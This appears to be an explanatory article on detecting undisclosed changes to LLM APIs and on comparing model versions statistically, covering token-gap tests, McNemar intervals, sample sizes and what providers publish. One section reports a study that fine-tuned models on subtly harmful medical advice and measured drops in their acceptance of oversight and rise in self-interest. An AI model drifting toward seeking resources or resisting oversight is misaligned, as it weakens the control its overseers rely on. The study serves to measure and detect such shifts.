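Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to do without log probabilities. They look for prompts on which the model is almost exactly undecided between two first tokens. If the scores of those tokens differ by *g*, the leader's probability at temperature *T* is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g/T}}$$

At a temperature of 0.01, a gap of 0.001 gives the leader a 52% chance and a gap of 0.05 gives it 99%. An update that widened the gap from 0.001 to 0.05 would go unnoticed in normal use, but on this prompt the model would go from choosing almost evenly to nearly always choosing the leader.

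Prompts that get more than one answer at the lowest temperature are easy to find. The researchers send random one-token prompts three times each at that temperature and keep those whose answers vary. They then send each of these prompts 50 times to establish a baseline. A later check uses three answers to each of five prompts. On nine open-weight models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year, compared with 0.61 for the MMD test at the same cost.

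The team found usable prompts on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate trial, they watched 53 endpoints for 23 days and saw lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms the cause of one change. On 29 January, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B. The causes of the other seven are unconfirmed.

### Changes in disposition

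Neither method can distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. Kaplan's instrument, published in October 2026, is meant to detect changes in a model's disposition, meaning stable tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests. It has 30 questions about self-interest (such as whether the model turns down access or resources its task doesn't need) and 30 about accepting human oversight, each in six wordings, plus 35 harmful requests. A second language model classifies the answers as aligned or not aligned.

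Kaplan first ran a null test by having each model answer every question twice and comparing the two sets of answers as if they came from different models. The true difference is zero, so about 5% of the 95% intervals should exclude zero by chance. On self-interest, 2 of 40 (5%) did.

The instrument's stated resolution is the smallest shift it would detect 80% of the time. For self-interest, this is about 3 points for Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning on, and between 6.5 and 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama 3.1 8B, whose answers vary more. Halving these figures would take four times as many questions. A better judge would help little, since the judge caused only 2% to 16% of the noise.

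Kaplan fine-tuned both models on 6,000 medical answers, varying the share that was subtly harmful to produce shifts of known strength. The table shows how many points lower the share of aligned self-interest answers was than for a model fine-tuned only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 | – |
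| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | – |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 18.6 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 26.5 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 30.6 |

With reasoning on, the model in the 75% row passes, and Kaplan could rule out a hidden shift of more than about 3 points. With reasoning off, the same weights were 30 points worse. A pass therefore applies only to the reasoning setting tested, and providers do change the default. An average can also hide a large change in one disposition. In a preliminary run, the overall score across seven dispositions fell by 2.6 points, well within the noise, while self-interest alone fell by about 18 points.

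Kaplan deliberately caused all of these shifts in two small open models and did not test a closed model or a provider's own update. The questions and the null test would work through any API, but nobody has shown how large a shift an ordinary update causes.

### One comparison in full

Now suppose a company has 500 questions typical of its work and wants to know whether a new model is worse at them. The old model gets 350 right (70%) and the new one 335 (67%). Since both answered the same questions, the company can also count how often they differed:

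| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 310 | 40 |
| **Old model wrong** | 25 | 125 |

On 435 questions the models did equally well or equally badly, so these don't help to separate them. On the other 65, two equally good models should win about half each. The old model won 40. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, measures how surprising that is. With *b* = 40 and *c* = 25,

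$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{225}{65} \approx 3.46$$

This gives a p-value of about 0.06, meaning two equally good models would differ by at least this much, in either direction, about 6% of the time. That is above the usual 5% threshold, so the company would report no significant fall.

A confidence interval is more useful. The fall is (*b* − *c*)/*N* = 15/500, or 3 points, and its standard error is

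$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{b+c}{N}-\left(\frac{b-c}{N}\right)^2\right]} = \sqrt{\frac{0.13-0.0009}{500}} \approx 0.0161$$

The 95% interval for the drop is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about −0.15 to 6.15 points. The new model could therefore be anywhere from very slightly better to about six points worse.

If the company had treated 70% and 67% as results from two unrelated sets of questions, the interval would have run from −2.8 to 8.8 percentage points, nearly twice as wide. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends calculating the interval from the differences on individual questions.

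Kübler's team, who work at Amazon, prefer a one-sided test that looks only for declines. A fair coin would land heads at least 40 times in 65 tosses about 4% of the time, so by this test the fall is significant. A company could fairly call it significant only if it had chosen the one-sided test in advance, rather than switching to it after seeing the 6%. The evidence is the same either way, which is a good reason to publish the interval and not just whether the fall is significant.

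### Why "no significant fall" doesn't mean "no worse"

The interval includes a loss of six points, so the company can't say that the new model is as good as the old one.

A claim such as "no more than 2 points worse" needs a non-inferiority test. As *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes it, the tester assumes that the new model is unacceptably worse unless the data refute this. The tester chooses the largest acceptable loss, called the margin, before seeing any results. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a margin of 2 points and requires the upper end of the 95% interval for the loss to be below it. In the example, the upper end is 6.15, well above the margin, so the new model fails the test.

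Even if the 65 changed answers had split about evenly, the new model would have failed the test, because the interval would have run from roughly −3.2 to 3.2 points. When the models disagree this often, 500 questions can't establish "no more than 2 points worse" unless the new model scores more than a point higher.

A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, compared each model's scores in the two languages. McNemar's test found a difference for four models, but none was larger than 4.8 points, which was within the paper's chosen margin of 10. The paper called such results "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent". A company with a margin of 2 points could reasonably disagree. The right margin depends on how serious a mistake would be, so a statistical test can't determine it.

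### How many questions are enough

The power of the two-sided test is approximately

$$\text{power} = \Phi\left(\delta\sqrt{N/f}-1.96\right)$$

where δ is the true fall, *f* is the share of questions on which only one model is right, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a fall of 3 points, *f* at 13% and 500 questions, the power is 46%. The company's test would have missed a real fall of this size more often than not.

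For 80% power, the number of questions must be

$$N = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 f}{\delta^2} = \frac{7.84\times 0.13}{0.03^2} \approx 1{,}130$$

| True fall | Questions needed for 80% power, if *f* is 13% |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 410 |
| 3 points | 1,130 |
| 2 points | 2,550 |
| 1 point | 10,200 |

If a new model is as good as the old one, a test needs about 2,550 questions to have an 80% chance of showing that the new model is no more than 2 points worse.

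Fewer questions are needed if the models disagree less. With *f* at 5%, about 440 are enough to detect a 3-point fall. But five wordings of the same question aren't five independent questions. In Kaplan's data, the similarity between answers to different wordings made the variance of some comparisons up to three times as large.

Testers can save money by dropping questions on which a model's result never changes. Kübler's team ran each of the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, ten times with some randomness in the model's answers. The model was always right or always wrong on 5,604 of them. Without those, the set was little more than half as long but kept 86% of the questions whose outcome changed when the team tried a 4-bit version of the model. This worked for compressed copies of one model, but a replacement with different training might fail on questions that its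 predecessor always got right, so a company changing models should be more careful about dropping them.

A replacement can change many answers without scoring worse overall. In the same experiments, one 8-bit version changed the outcome on 8.7% of questions with no fall in the overall score. Another changed 9.0% and lost 0.8 points, a small drop that the test easily detected with 25,282 questions.

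### Testing many tasks at once

Someone who runs 24 separate benchmarks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, has about a 71% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it from 5% to about 0.2%. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for such comparisons, applied corrections of this kind to a public leaderboard and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were no longer significant.

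A stricter threshold also makes real falls harder to detect. Kübler and colleagues suggest three ways to combine tasks. One is to pool all the questions into a single test, which is best when a model has got slightly worse at everything. Another is to take the task with the most striking fall and calculate how often chance alone would produce a fall that striking among so many tasks. The third, Fisher's method, is a compromise between these and adds up the logarithms of the tasks' p-values.

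Suppose there are ten tasks. On nine of them, each model wins 20 of the changed answers, but on the tenth the old model wins 30 and the new one wins 10. The pooled score is 210 to 190, which is not an unusual difference. The tenth task alone has a one-sided p-value of about 0.001, which is below the threshold even after lowering it to 0.005 to account for ten tests.

### A checklist for a fair comparison

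1. Save the old model's answers while it is still running, with the prompts, settings and dates, and run everything twice to measure the noise. OpenAI's API can list a shutdown date for each model, so a program can watch for one.

2. Tune the prompts for both models. Sending the old model's prompt unchanged to the new one shows what will happen on the day of the switch. To learn what the new model can do, the company should put equal effort into a prompt for each model, using practice questions that aren't in the final test. Otherwise the winner may simply be the model for which somebody tried more prompts.

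3. Mark every answer both strictly, exactly as the customer's software would receive it, and leniently, after removing any extra text. For GPT-4's code in June 2023, the two methods gave 10% and 70%. If only the strict score falls, a few lines of code may solve the problem. Some answers need a human judge. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, describe how the software company Verint chose replacement models for a question-answering service with 5.3 million interactions a month. They used a limited number of human judgments to calibrate automatic scores, and they checked refusals and style as well as correctness.

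4. Include questions with every possible answer. A test made up only of prime numbers made GPT-4's change of habit look like a collapse. A company that uses a model to find a certain clause in contracts needs some contracts that have the clause and some that don't, with a separate score for each. Tests of refusals need harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones.

5. Use the same settings as the real product, including the reasoning effort, system prompt and tools. Run both models over the same days, too. Kaplan's readings of one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers.

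6. Decide on the tasks, the margin and the statistical test before looking at the results.

7. Keep some questions private. Published questions can end up in training data, and a newer model has had more time to pick them up, so leaks tend to flatter the replacement. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a permanent set of questions and on a fresh one. It treats a changed outcome on the permanent set as a reason to look at that request, not as a failure, because the new outcome may be better. A provider does receive every question that a customer sends to its API, so even a private set needs new questions from time to time.

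*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automating such checks and blocking a new version until it meets set standards. This works only if the customer calls the model by a dated name, which lets them decide when to switch.

### What providers publish

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, scored nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. These are some of the results:

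| What the company publishes or allows | Companies, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 |
| Safety results with numbers | 7 |
| A documented way to stay on one exact version | 5 |
| Independent benchmarking, under its terms of service | 3 |
| A list showing which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Release notes that flag changes relevant to safety | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 |
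| A way to verify that the API serves the version in the safety report | 0 |

Only Anthropic's safety report names the snapshot, and some of its figures come from other internal versions. None of the seven companies with a chatbot says which exact snapshot the chatbot uses. One person did the scoring, and the co-author checked the evidence. The scores measure only what companies disclose. The benchmarking figure is debatable, because Cohere's terms forbid benchmarking outright but the other five companies in the restrictive group only have clauses about competing products, which might not cover an independent test.

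Some companies already publish more. Replicate, a hosting company, labels each deployment with a content hash, a code computed from the files, so any change to the files produces a different code. A tester can record the code and request the same version later, but still has to trust Replicate to run the files that match the code. Of the seven hosts in the study, only Together AI states the numerical precision of the models it hosts. There seems to be no technical reason more companies couldn't do the same.

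Abraham and Bucknall want fixed rules about when a provider must report a change. A large shift in a model's abilities or refusals would require a new safety evaluation. A measurable drift in the model's answers to a large set of prompts would require updated documentation. Providers would have to record any change to the system prompt, filters, routing or reasoning budget in a public log within a set time. Abraham and Bucknall also want legal protection for people who benchmark models in good faith. They admit that a provider could keep its model's answers to the test prompts steady while the model drifted elsewhere, and suggest changing the prompts regularly. Their thresholds are only examples, and providers would probably resist the extra cost.

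OpenAI's notice periods give customers time to run the old and new models side by side, but the company is withdrawing Evals, its own tool for comparing them. It has made Evals read-only, set a shutdown date of 30 November 2026 and recommended Promptfoo instead.

Companies could also make their launch announcements much more useful, with little extra work, by publishing the result for each question along with the overall scores. Anyone could then fill in the four-cell table and work out the interval. A reader who sees only scores of 70% and 67% can't tell whether 15 answers went from right to wrong and none improved, or 90 went from right to wrong and 75 from wrong to right.
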